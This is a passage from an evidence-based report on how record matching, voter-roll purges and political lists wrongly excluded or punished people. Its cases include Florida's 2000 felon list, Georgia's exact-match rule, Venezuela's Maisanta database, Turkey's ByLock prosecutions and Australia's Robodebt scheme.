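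State officials chose looser matching than DBT advised. The company recommended an exact match on first and middle names, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election*. The state accepted these names in either order, so that Deborah Ann could match Ann Deborah, and accepted last names that were 90 percent alike. The Los Angeles Times' *Florida Net Too Wide in Purge of Voter Rolls* (2001) gives the threshold as 80 percent. A lawyer for the state's elections division wrote that it wanted "to capture more names that possibly aren't matches" and leave the final decision to the county election supervisors.

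DBT tested its accuracy by checking 6,760 records by hand, found five errors and reported a confidence level of 99.9 percent. But as the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights describes it, the test was for ineligible voters whom the method had missed, so it could not show how many eligible voters the method had wrongly flagged.

The list of April 2000 named about 65,800 possible felons. About 8,000 of them were included because DBT had used a list of Texans convicted only of misdemeanours. The corrected list in May named 57,746 people. Counties handled the list very differently. Miami-Dade told voters by letter that they had a felony conviction and would lose their registration in 30 days unless the office heard otherwise. Leon County also set a 30-day limit in its letter but admitted that it did not know whether the list was accurate. In Madison County, the supervisor, Linda Howell, chose not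 to use the 2000 list. She had herself received a letter from the state police calling her a felon.

In Miami-Dade, at least 14.1 percent of the 5,762 names on the June 1999 list were wrong. Of the people listed, 327 appealed successfully, and the county later identified another 485 who should not have been on the list or had regained their rights. Stuart (2002), in *Databases, Felons, and Voting*, estimates that probably more than 25 percent of the names on the 2000 list were errors.

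The list had a clear disparate impact, but the evidence on racial error rates depends on whether the comparison is among all residents or only those listed. Black people made up about 20 percent of Miami-Dade's population, 65 percent of the names on its two lists, and 51 percent of the successful appeals. Black residents were therefore much more likely than others to need to appeal. Among the people listed, however, 9.9 percent of whites appealed successfully, compared with 8.7 percent of Hispanics and 5.1 percent of Black people, as calculated from U.S. Commission on Civil Rights figures. The list may have been more accurate for Black voters, or wrongly listed Black voters may have appealed less often. The commission gives no racial breakdown of the 485 other errors.

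George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes. About 2,700 wrongful removals would have cost Al Gore a net 537 votes if half of those removed would have voted, 70 percent of them for Gore. If the whole 2000 list had Miami-Dade's minimum error rate, about 8,100 people were wrongly listed. But some counties ignored the list, and many wrongly listed voters appealed in time. Supervisors did not have to report whom they removed, so nobody can calculate the actual effect.

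There is less evidence of partisan intent. The Los Angeles Times reviewed thousands of pages of records and found no sign of an illegal conspiracy to stop Black people from voting. Stuart found, however, that counties with Democratic supervisors were less likely to use the list than those with Republican ones.

In 2004 Florida prepared another felon list, then scrapped it. The Sun Journal (2004) reported that the new list missed most felons who classified themselves as Hispanic. A voter's race now had to match the criminal record, but the criminal database had no Hispanic category. Requiring race to match could prevent some of the false matches of 2000, such as a white Florida voter whom DBT had linked to a Black man convicted in Ohio. But it also left out a group that often voted Republican in Florida, while the list still included Black Democrats who had regained the right to vote.

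### Interstate Crosscheck

States used the Crosscheck programme to compare their voter rolls and find people registered in more than one state. It matched records on first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million registrations, and the total announced the next year was 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs of registrations that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa in 2012. For 34,900 pairs, both states had the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. The digits matched in 25,987 of these pairs, or about three-quarters, which were almost certainly one person registered twice. The other quarter were different people. At least one number was missing for the other 65 percent of pairs, so an official could not have checked those matches this way.

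The researchers then checked which of the 25,987 duplicate registrations people had used to vote in 2012:

| Registration used to vote | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 7 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 |
| Only the one with the later or an unknown date | 9,430 |
| Neither | 14,008 |

Crosscheck advised states to cancel the registration with the earlier date if the Social Security digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. Among pairs that met these conditions, cancelling every earlier registration could have impeded 2,542 apparently legitimate votes to stop seven double votes, or more than 300 for each double vote. The earlier registration is sometimes the current one because people move back to a state where they used to live. The dates are also not always comparable, because some states record when a person first registered and others record when the entry was last updated.

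Iowa's pairs may not be typical of the country, but Goel and colleagues point out that even if double voting were five to ten times as common, the legitimate votes impeded by the policy would still far outnumber the double votes it prevented. So besides identifying the right person, officials have to know which of that person's registrations is out of date.

### Georgia's exact-match rule

Georgia used matching to check new applicants. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires states to compare registration applications with driver's licence records, but it does not specify what should happen when they differ. Georgia compared first name, last name, date of birth, licence number and Social Security number, and used federal Social Security records for people without a licence.

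A strict matching rule makes more errors with each field it compares. If each of five fields has an independent 2 percent chance of a typing error or an outdated entry, 9.6 percent of correct applications will fail. Hyphens, apostrophes and spaces in names add to the risk. *Fair Fight Action, Inc. v. Raffensperger* (N.D. Ga. 2021) quotes testimony in which the state's own general counsel called the error rate of the Social Security check "pretty ridiculous" and put it at "20 or 30 percent".

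In 2009, when Georgia still needed preclearance, the Justice Department refused to approve the programme because its errors fell disproportionately on minority voters. In 2010 it accepted a revised version with daily monitoring and prompt notice to applicants. In 2017, after *Shelby County* had ended preclearance, Georgia put the matching rule into statute. The state held applications with mismatched details as "pending" and rejected them if the applicant did not resolve the problem within 26 months.

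In October 2018, more than 53,000 voter registrations were on hold in Georgia. Nearly 70 percent came from Black applicants, according to an Associated Press analysis reported by NBC Boston. The state's population was about 32 percent Black. Brian Kemp, the secretary of state, was overseeing the election while running for governor against Stacey Abrams, who would have been the country's first Black woman governor. His dual role alone does not show why the matching rule existed.

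A pending registration did not necessarily prevent someone from voting. The state maintained that these applicants could still vote by showing photo identification, but Mother Jones reported in *Despite Brian Kemp's Promises ...* that polling places had turned some of them away. Kemp won by about 55,000 votes, more than the number of registrations on hold. Abrams needed about 17,500 more votes to force a runoff. The pending registrations could account for that shortfall only if a large share of the applicants had been unable to vote and had strongly favoured her.

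In 2019, Georgia began adding most of these applicants to the roll but required them to show identification when they voted. Nearly 47,000 registrations were still flagged when ProPublica examined them for the 2020 elections. Applicants listed as non-citizens in driver's licence records stayed off the roll until they proved their citizenship. This could affect people who became citizens after getting a licence.

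After a trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia ruled in 2022 that the matching rules violated neither the Constitution nor the Voting Rights Act. According to the law firm Robbins, the judge considered the burden relatively low and said the challengers had produced no evidence that any actual voters were harmed. The racial disparity in flags was large, but the number of wrongful exclusions was unknown.

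### Loose removal and strict admission

Florida and Georgia chose opposite matching rules, but the extra errors under both affected eligible voters. Someone could lose a registration because of a match in Florida or because of the lack of one in Georgia.

| Purpose | Effect of a looser rule | Effect of a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removing people who match a list of ineligible voters | Flags more eligible voters | Leaves more ineligible people on the roll |
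| Admitting people who match an identity record | Accepts more false details | Delays or rejects more eligible applicants |

Loose and strict matching can both burden the same group. Black Floridians were heavily over-represented in the felony records, so a loose search produced more potential false matches among them. Georgia's general counsel testified that his office knew the applicants who failed the state's strict check were largely African American. The check also flagged applicants with double surnames or unusual spellings. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of matching methods, cites research by Ted Enamorado showing that Georgia's rule could predominantly affect non-white voters.

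A government that wanted to shrink a group's vote could therefore use loose matching to remove voters and require exact matches from new registrants. The same rules would also appeal to officials who worried much more about ineligible voters than about excluding eligible ones. Georgia's decision to keep its rule after learning whom it hurt is stronger evidence of intent than the choice of threshold, though the state softened the rule's consequences in 2019.

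### Wisconsin's suspected movers

Wisconsin provides unusually direct evidence of how often voters were wrongly flagged as having moved. In October 2017 the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit organisation through which states share records, gave Wisconsin the names of 341,855 registered voters who appeared to have moved. The state sent them postcards, and 6,153 people replied that their address was still correct. The state removed the other 335,702 from the roll.

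Some of these people came to vote in a primary in February 2018. The state then restored 12,133 registrations that seemed to have been removed by mistake and printed separate poll books for most of the remaining suspected movers. These voters could vote under their old address if they signed the book to confirm that they still lived there.

Huber and colleagues collected these books from a random sample of wards and compared 60,145 names with the state's voter file before and after the 2018 elections. They estimated that about 4 percent of the suspected movers voted at the address that ERIC had flagged as out of date. This is a minimum, because people who had not moved but did not vote left no evidence. The share was about 9 percent among suspected movers who voted anywhere in Wisconsin, which the researchers regard as a likely upper bound.

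Their estimates imply that the postcard caught few of the mistakes. At least 9,000 people in the books voted from their old address, in addition to the 12,133 whom the state had restored and the 6,153 who had replied. If all of them still lived where they were registered, fewer than one in four had returned the card. Some recipients mistake such cards for junk mail or a scam, and others never receive them.

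The errors also differed by race. About 6.5 percent of minority voters in the books voted at the flagged address, compared with 2.7 percent of whites. Comparing people within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third. Apartment buildings, with their complicated addresses, explained less of the gap than Huber and colleagues had expected. The researchers suspect frequent moves, which make it hard to tell from old records which address is current. They do not suggest that anyone targeted minorities.

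The evidence from Wisconsin's poll books is stronger than a difference in removal rates because it helped to distinguish wrongful exclusions from overdue corrections. After *Shelby County*, officials removed a larger share of registrations in counties that had previously needed preclearance, but those removals could have been of either kind. Huber and colleagues stress that most of ERIC's flags were right, and they do not recommend that states stop using ERIC.

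### The National Voter Registration Act and *Husted*

Most states could not have removed Wisconsin's suspected movers so quickly. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 covers 44 states but exempts Wisconsin, which lets people register on election day. In the covered states, an election office that thinks a voter has left the area must get written confirmation from the voter or send a notice with a prepaid return card. If the voter doesn't reply, the office must keep the name on the roll until the voter has missed two federal general elections. In the meantime it can mark the voter inactive, which may mean fewer official mailings and extra checks at the polls.

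The act also requires states to finish any systematic removal programme at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. This leaves time to find and correct mistakes. In *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), a federal appeals court applied the deadline to Florida's search for non-citizens, which had used SAVE, a federal immigration database.

The 90-day limit does not apply to removals for death or a criminal conviction, and the two-election wait applies only to suspected moves, so neither rule would have stopped Florida's felon list. The wait did apply in Indiana, which had planned to cancel registrations matched by Crosscheck without it. A federal appeals court blocked the plan in 2019.

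In *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Ohio's process for removing people from its voter rolls by five votes to four. Ohio sent a notice to anyone who had not voted for two years, and removed those who neither replied nor voted during the next four. The National Voter Registration Act forbids removing people because they failed to vote, but the majority reasoned that Ohio did not remove anyone solely for not voting, since those removed had also failed to answer the notice.

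Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent questioned whether failing to reply to a notice was evidence that a voter had moved. Ohio sent about 1.5 million notices in 2012. About 60,000 people replied that they had moved, 235,000 replied that they had not, and more than a million did not reply. About four-fifths of the replies therefore came from people who said they had not moved, though they may not have been typical of non-respondents. Justice Samuel Alito answered for the majority that the Court had to decide whether Ohio had followed the law, not whether its method was ideal.

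Justice Sonia Sotomayor, also dissenting, pointed to the removal of 10 percent of voters in mostly Black neighbourhoods of downtown Cincinnati, compared with 4 percent in a mostly white suburb. These figures have the same weakness as those for removals after *Shelby County*, because they include correct removals. The partisan effect in an ordinary election is probably small, since people who have not voted for six years are unlikely to vote in the next one, but it could be larger when an unusual election brings infrequent voters back.

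### Voter identification laws and turnout

The best-known evidence that voting barriers have little effect on turnout comes from identification laws. In *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, Cantoni and Pons (2021) followed voters nationwide from 2008 to 2018 and compared turnout changes in states that adopted strict identification laws with those in other states. Their most demanding analysis estimated that turnout fell by 0.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 2.8. They found no significant fall in turnout in any racial or party group.

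Campaigns may have offset some of the laws' effects. Cantoni and Pons found that non-white voters in states with strict laws became more likely to report contact from a campaign. Harden and Campos (2023), in *Who Benefits from Voter Identification Laws?*, found that the laws had negligible average effects on either party's election results between 2003 and 2020, and that the earliest laws, if anything, helped Democrats.

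But a statewide average can hide a drop in turnout among the few people who lack identification. Grimmer and Yoder (2022), in *The Durable Differential Deterrent Effects of Strict Photo Identification Laws*, studied North Carolina, where about 3 percent of voters had no qualifying document. The state enforced its law in the 2016 primary, and a court suspended it before the general election. Turnout among people without identification still fell by 2.6 points in that election, relative to similar people who had it. Across the whole electorate, that is less than a tenth of a point, far too little to show up in the national study.

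These studies are good evidence against claims that an ordinary identification law will transform an election. They are weaker evidence about wrongful removal from the roll, which people may not discover until they arrive to vote. A campaign can remind voters to get identification, but one that works from the current roll will not find people who have been removed.

Researchers have much less evidence on how wrongful removals affect turnout. To measure this, they would need to know whom an election office flagged, who was eligible, and who regained their registration before the election. ERIC's agreement prevents member states from giving researchers its lists, and Huber and colleagues could study Wisconsin only because state law made the poll books public.

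## Lists and scores used against political opponents, 2003–2022

The American matching programmes searched for felons, duplicate registrations and people who had moved, and there is little direct evidence that anyone designed them to hurt a party. In Venezuela, Turkey and China, officials took away the jobs, passports or freedom to travel of people on lists of the government's suspected opponents or critics. Intent is easier to establish in these cases because some officials announced it, one explained it in a phone call that the victim recorded, and the Communist Party's own inspectors documented it in China.

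### From a recall petition to the Maisanta database

Venezuela's constitution allows a recall vote on a president halfway through the term if a fifth of registered voters sign a petition. Opponents of President Hugo Chávez gathered signatures for a vote on his rule three times between November 2002 and December 2003. The Supreme Court blocked the first attempt, and the National Electoral Council rejected the second because people had signed too early. In the third, nearly 3.5 million people signed at stations that the council supervised, giving their names, identity card numbers and fingerprints.

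In *Case of San Miguel Sosa et al. v. Venezuela* (2018), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights describes how these signatures became a public list. In January 2004 Chávez authorised a congressman, Luis Tascón, to get copies of the forms from the council. Tascón put the data on a website where anyone could enter an identity card number and see whether its holder had signed. The stated purpose was to expose forgeries, and the court accepted that an official facing a recall has a legitimate interest in checking the signatures. But the council handed over the forms without any safeguard against reprisals, even though Chávez had already warned signers that "your name will be recorded for history". In March the health minister said, "Those who have signed are out," and later withdrew the remark.

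That same month, the vice president ended the contracts of Rocío San Miguel, a legal adviser at the National Border Council, and two of her colleagues. All three had signed the recall petition. The termination letters gave no reason, and the contracts allowed either side to end them with a month's notice. But San Miguel recorded a call in which the council's executive secretary objected that "you're signing a petition to recall the guy who is paying you". Venezuela's ombudsman closed the women's complaint on the grounds that the council had only used its power under the contracts. The Inter-American Court found in 2018 that the real motive for the dismissals was reprisal. In January 2024, the court was still reminding the government of a deadline that had passed in May 2019 (*Caso San Miguel Sosa y otras vs. Venezuela*, 2024).

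In 2004 someone compiled the third petition into a computer program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. According to Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009) in *The Price of Political Opposition*, a user who entered an identity card number saw the voter's name, birth date and address, whether they had signed, and which of several government social programmes they used. The program's makers had evidently merged the electoral roll with benefit records. Copies spread through the public sector after Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004.

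### What the list cost the people on it

Hsieh and colleagues obtained Maisanta and linked it to Venezuela's national household survey. The survey did not give names, so they matched people on birth date, gender and a small local district. They kept a match only when these details fit one voter, or several voters who had all signed in the same way. This left 145,937 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006. The researchers compared their earnings and employment before and after the list circulated.

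The gaps between signers and non-signers barely changed until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by 5 percent relative to non-signers' earnings, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The published version (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) puts the employment loss at 1.3 points.

Comparing people who signed different petitions gives the best evidence that the list itself caused the losses. The names from all three petitions had been online at some point, but Maisanta included only those from the third. People who signed the third petition lost about 9 percent of their earnings, while those who signed only the first or second had no measurable loss. Both groups had publicly opposed Chávez, so if his opponents had been doing worse in general, both would probably have lost earnings.

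Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether a downturn in the kinds of work signers did could explain their losses. Non-signers with similar schooling, or in the same occupations and industries, showed no comparable loss. Signers became about a tenth less likely to hold public jobs and more likely to work in the informal sector, where pay and security are worse. Before Maisanta spread, signers were already moving into informal work in 2003 and 2004, and the earnings of third-petition signers had fallen by about 3 percent. These early losses could still reflect reprisals, because Tascón's website was online for part of that time, but they make Maisanta's separate effect harder to isolate.

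The researchers roughly estimate that the punishment also reduced the country's output by about 3 percent of GDP, because it pushed people into jobs that suited them less well. The estimate assumes that workers and employers share the gains from a good match equally.

The list did less to protect Chávez from the recall itself. The council questioned 1.2 million signatures and required the signers to return in May 2004 to confirm them. By then, anyone could look the signers up. More than half returned, enough to force the vote. Chávez won by 5.8 million votes to 4 million, but the 4 million who voted against him in secret outnumbered those who had signed the third petition. Most of the measured losses of work and pay came after he won.

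### Food boxes and the fatherland card

Under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, the government gained influence over far more people through food. *How Clientelism Works* (Rodríguez, 2024) describes a programme of subsidised food boxes that began in 2016 and grew to reach about 90 percent of households. Pro-government organisations appoint most members of the local committees that distribute the boxes. One committee member said openly that the president's supporters came first when food ran short.

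The government also introduced the *carnet de la patria*, or fatherland card. In 2017 it hired the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE to build the card's database and payment system, as the Taipei Times (2018) reports, and it increasingly linked the card to food, health care and other programmes. The database records cardholders' family, income, property, medical history, benefits and party membership, according to *Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018), a summary by Caracas Chronicles, a site fiercely critical of the government.

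At elections, party workers set up booths called red points next to polling stations. The Wilson Center's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* reports that voters had to renew their cards at these booths during the 2017 regional elections. Before the 2018 presidential election, Maduro told a rally that he was considering a prize for people who voted with the card. "You give, I give," he said. He later backed away from the promise.

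Maduro's own words show the government wanted voters to connect benefits with voting. There is less evidence that it used the card to cut people off from benefits. A scan after voting shows that someone turned up, but not which candidate they chose. In Caracas Chronicles' *Desolation and Fear Reign on Election Day at Gran Misión Vivienda Venezuela* (2018), a voter called Gloria says she voted "just in case", then scanned her card and hoped for a bonus. Her account suggests that uncertainty about what the government knew could be enough to get someone to vote. The card was also a poor way to identify opponents, because almost everybody needed one. Caracas Chronicles' *The Carnet de la Patria Can't Hold Us Down* (2018) put the number of holders at close to twenty million, far more than the government's remaining supporters.

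Surveys often find that government supporters receive more benefits, but this does not prove that officials favour them. If the government offers everyone a food box in return for a promise to vote for it, its supporters lose nothing by accepting, but some opponents will refuse. Supporters will then be over-represented among recipients even though everyone received the same offer.

Rodríguez used an unexpected election to avoid this problem. In November 2021 the opposition candidate Freddy Superlano was ahead in the count for governor of Barinas, Chávez's home state. The Supreme Court stopped the count and ordered a new election, on the ground that the comptroller general had barred Superlano from office. The electoral authorities had not received notice of the ban before the vote. By disqualifying a candidate after he appeared to have won, the government used an eligibility decision more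 directly than it ever used the card.

The new election gave the government a sudden reason to seek votes in Barinas but not in the neighbouring state of Apure. Rodríguez surveyed 2,500 heads of household in the two states and estimated, after adjusting for differences between households and periods, that the second campaign nearly quadrupled the odds of receiving a box in Barinas. The raw figures are less clear, since the share of all households receiving boxes rose less in Barinas than in Apure. People who had voted for third-party candidates gained the most, receiving about a quarter more boxes than government voters.

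The government seems to have used the extra food to try to win over undecided voters, but it still lost the new election by 14 points. People whose deliveries increased were somewhat more likely to switch to the government, but the link was no longer statistically significant when Rodríguez compared voters within the same municipality. Households could get food boxes without registering through the card's system, so these results concern the food programme more than the database.

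Holding local office did not entrench the ruling party either. Di Bonifacio, Merzoni and Trombetta (2024), in *Incumbency Effect in Competitive Autocracies*, compared municipalities the party had narrowly won with those it had narrowly lost. Where it had won, voters were 24 percentage points less likely to choose a pro-government mayor at the next election, mainly because more people turned out.

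In Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the opposition published tallies that gave its candidate 66 percent and Maduro 31 percent, according to Catalyst McGill's *El Carnet de la Patria*. The authorities declared Maduro the winner and refused to publish detailed counts. More than 17 million people had registered for the homeland card by then. If the tallies are right, the card did not secure Maduro a majority, and he stayed in office by other means.

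### Turkey's decrees, app users and scores

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whose movement it calls FETÖ and treats as a terrorist organisation. It then used emergency decrees to dismiss suspected members from public jobs. Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, lost his post under Decree 672 and later faced prosecution (Turkut, 2023, *'Article 7' Shockwaves, ByLock and Beyond*).

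Many of the people dismissed also lost their passports, according to *Turkey's Post-2016 Purge by the Numbers* (2026), from TRNEWS, a blog that relays the work of an advocacy group. Within days of the coup attempt, the education ministry also revoked the licences of about 21,000 teachers at private schools. A government can dismiss only its own employees, but it can shut people out of private work by revoking their licences and stop them from looking for work abroad by cancelling their passports.

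Prosecutors found many of their suspects through ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. It was free and open to the public, as Ozalp writes in *Unlawful Data Access and Abuse of Metadata for Mass Persecution of Dissidents*, but the government maintained that only Gülen's followers used it. Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation based in Britain, counts more than 90,000 people who lost their jobs or were under arrest at some point because of alleged ByLock use. Turkish courts accepted use of the app alone as proof of membership in an armed terrorist organisation, according to Statewatch's *ByLock prosecutions and the right to fair trial in Turkey*.

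The list of ByLock users wrongly included thousands of people. In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that 11,480 phone numbers had connected to ByLock's servers only because other apps had redirected them there. Prosecutors had assumed that if the server records showed contact from a phone, its owner had used the app. By then, some of these people had spent months without a job or in prison.

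In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that the teacher's conviction had violated three rights. Turkish law required proof that a member of a terrorist organisation had acted knowingly and intentionally, but the Turkish courts had in effect presumed this from his use of ByLock. They had also denied him a fair chance to challenge the electronic evidence, and had counted his membership of a teachers' union and an association against him. The judges found the first violation by 11 votes to 6, the second by 16 to 1 and the third unanimously, according to the court's press release, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). About 8,500 similar applications were waiting, and the court told Turkey to correct the way its judges handled ByLock evidence in general.

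Turkey's armed forces also used a scoring system. Statewatch's *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* describes the "FETÖ-meter", an Excel-based program that scored officers using hundreds of details about their education, careers, activities, family and contacts. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı created it and a special navy office ran it, according to Byline Times' *Turkish Military Targeted by Sinister Algorithm Following 2016 Coup* (2021). Because the score covered family and contacts, an officer could fall under suspicion for something a relative had done.

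There is good evidence that the system existed and what it was for, since its defenders and critics agree on both. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018) presents it as a success in finding infiltrators. The number of people it affected is less certain. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *New report sheds light on algorithm used to persecute alleged members* attributes more than 13,000 dismissals to the scores, whereas Balkan Insight's *Turkish Army Uses Algorithm to 'Persecute' Gulenists* (2021) gives more than 20,000. Both cite the same Statewatch report, which relies heavily on interviews with exiled officers who had been targets. Neither number shows how many of those dismissed had belonged to the Gülen movement.

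The case for calling the Turkish purge political persecution is stronger for people like Yalçınkaya, a schoolteacher, than for soldiers, because any government would look for plotters in its army after a coup attempt. The courts convicted Yalçınkaya over an app and two organisations. Verfassungsblog's *Strasburg Weighs In On Political Persecution In Turkey* (2023) notes that the government closed both organisations by decree.

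### Red health codes in Henan

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured code on their phones to travel or enter public places. A green code let them move freely, while a red one did not. In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province stopped paying out deposits, and hundreds of customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Several of them had green codes that turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station, as Chang and Luo (2022) report in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*.

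The pattern of red codes exposed the officials. According to Sixth Tone, 1,317 depositors received red codes, but only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou. A local outbreak could not explain why the other 871 received red codes at the same time, when their only obvious link was an account at one of the banks. Depositors complained online and to journalists. The city's disciplinary authorities announced an investigation on 17 June and published their findings five days later.

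Asia Financial reported that two officials in the city's epidemic command, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had "decided without authorisation" to turn the codes red and keep the depositors away. Feng lost his party title and his post, and Zhang was demoted, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Three others who had carried out the order received lesser penalties. Lawyers said that liability for the invasion of privacy remained unresolved.

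An official admission is unusually strong evidence of intent, though an inquiry that blames two local officials also protects their superiors. Depositors reported red codes again in July, so the practice, or at least the suspicion of it, continued. The depositors wanted their savings back and were not an opposition movement, but the officials treated their planned protest as a threat to public order.

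### Data, dependence and the effect on power

| System | Source of political data | What people depended on | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maisanta | Petition signatures | Mainly public jobs | Managers in many agencies |
| Fatherland card | Scans after voting, party membership | Food, health care, bonuses | Local committees and party workers |
| ByLock list and FETÖ-meter | Server records, personal files | Jobs, liberty | Prosecutors, judges and a navy office |
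| Henan health codes | Identity of bank depositors | Freedom to travel | Five city officials |

Political data was the hardest part to obtain. Venezuela had an exceptionally good list only because the recall rules made millions of people reveal their opposition in writing. The card never produced data as precise because the ballot stayed secret. A government without such a list would have to use a proxy. Officials already controlled jobs, food and travel permits, but some had to be willing to use that control, and in Henan five were enough.

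All of these systems soon became public knowledge, and the authorities in Venezuela and Turkey did not try to hide theirs. Hsieh and colleagues reproduce a Caracas billboard that read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." This publicity was useful because a punishment deters other people only if they hear about it. Officials did hide the reason in individual cases, as the border council did by using its notice clause. The Henan officials wanted to keep the whole operation secret, but the people they targeted were already in touch with one another and could compare their phones.

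The evidence that these systems hurt people is much stronger than the evidence that they kept a government in power. Chávez survived the recall before Maisanta did most of its harm, and Maduro's food boxes did not prevent his party from losing Barinas. The red codes in Henan delayed a protest by a few weeks at most.

Turkey is the most likely case of entrenchment. The purge removed judges, prosecutors, police officers, army officers and teachers, and the government could influence who replaced them. Some of the purged institutions would later hear appeals from the people who had been dismissed. But the Gülen movement was not a political party, and its suspected members could still vote if they stayed out of prison, so any advantage to the government came from control of the state rather than a smaller opposition vote.

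## Welfare automation failures and their political effects, 2013–2023

Between 2013 and 2023, welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States wrongly billed, accused or cut off hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody has shown that these agencies were looking for supporters of any party, whereas the managers who used Maisanta and the prosecutors who used the ByLock list were looking for a particular kind of person. The welfare failures still matter to the question of entrenchment because one bad rule reached a great many people before anyone stopped it, and because people who lose benefits may take less part in politics afterwards.

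### Robodebt and averaged income

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records may show only what an employer paid over a whole year. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court describes how the Department of Human Services used these records under the Robodebt scheme between about July 2015 and November 2019. The department spread the recorded income evenly over the period it covered and compared the result with the fortnightly income that people had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the department suspected an overpayment.

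Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The worker truthfully reports no income while unemployed. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. In this example, the benefit is a hypothetical A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

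| | Income per fortnight while working | Income per fortnight while unemployed | Benefit due per fortnight while unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$600 |
| Averaged | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$150 |

The worker appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, but owes nothing. Averaging also understates the worker's income in the first half of the year, but this doesn't reduce the calculated debt because the worker claimed no benefit then.

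Income averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year. It fails for people whose earnings rise and fall, including many who need benefits for part of a year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the later public inquiry gave the example of students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

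A person who received a notice had to explain the difference, and the department did not have to prove the debt. Because the scheme went back to 2010–11, this could mean finding payslips from a job that had ended years before. If no explanation arrived, the department recorded a debt and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

According to Beach's figures, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. When the department recalculated certain debts from proper records, the new figure matched or exceeded the amount it had already collected. So the number of unlawful debts is larger than the number of people who owed nothing.

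### The warnings about Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a paper that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the paper and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

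By 3 March, the proposal for the cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method for assessing income would not change. The cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Some people challenged their debts at a tribunal and won. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department generally did not appeal against them. An appeal would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme. The department could therefore lose a case and keep sending the same notice to everyone else. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. It lasted almost three more years, until the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato,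 a former student.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony, reported in July 2023. The commission wrote in its summary that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. It also found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denied.

The government had already paid A$112 million in 2021 to settle a class action. The commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled this claim too, so no court has decided whether it was true.

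The second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, is worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the A$475 million set aside for compensation, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Many will receive a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750, and others can claim more if they prove greater losses. People can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them and a Robodebt contributed to that death. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

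### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It pays in advance and checks afterwards, so even honest parents can owe money back. In 2013, Dutch news media reported that gangs had claimed allowances for people from Bulgaria who did not live in the Netherlands, and parliament demanded tougher checks.

From that year, the authority used a risk model to help choose which applications to examine. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but were not told why those scores were high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A parent's right to the allowance depended on lawful residence, not on citizenship, and in 2020 the Dutch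 data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

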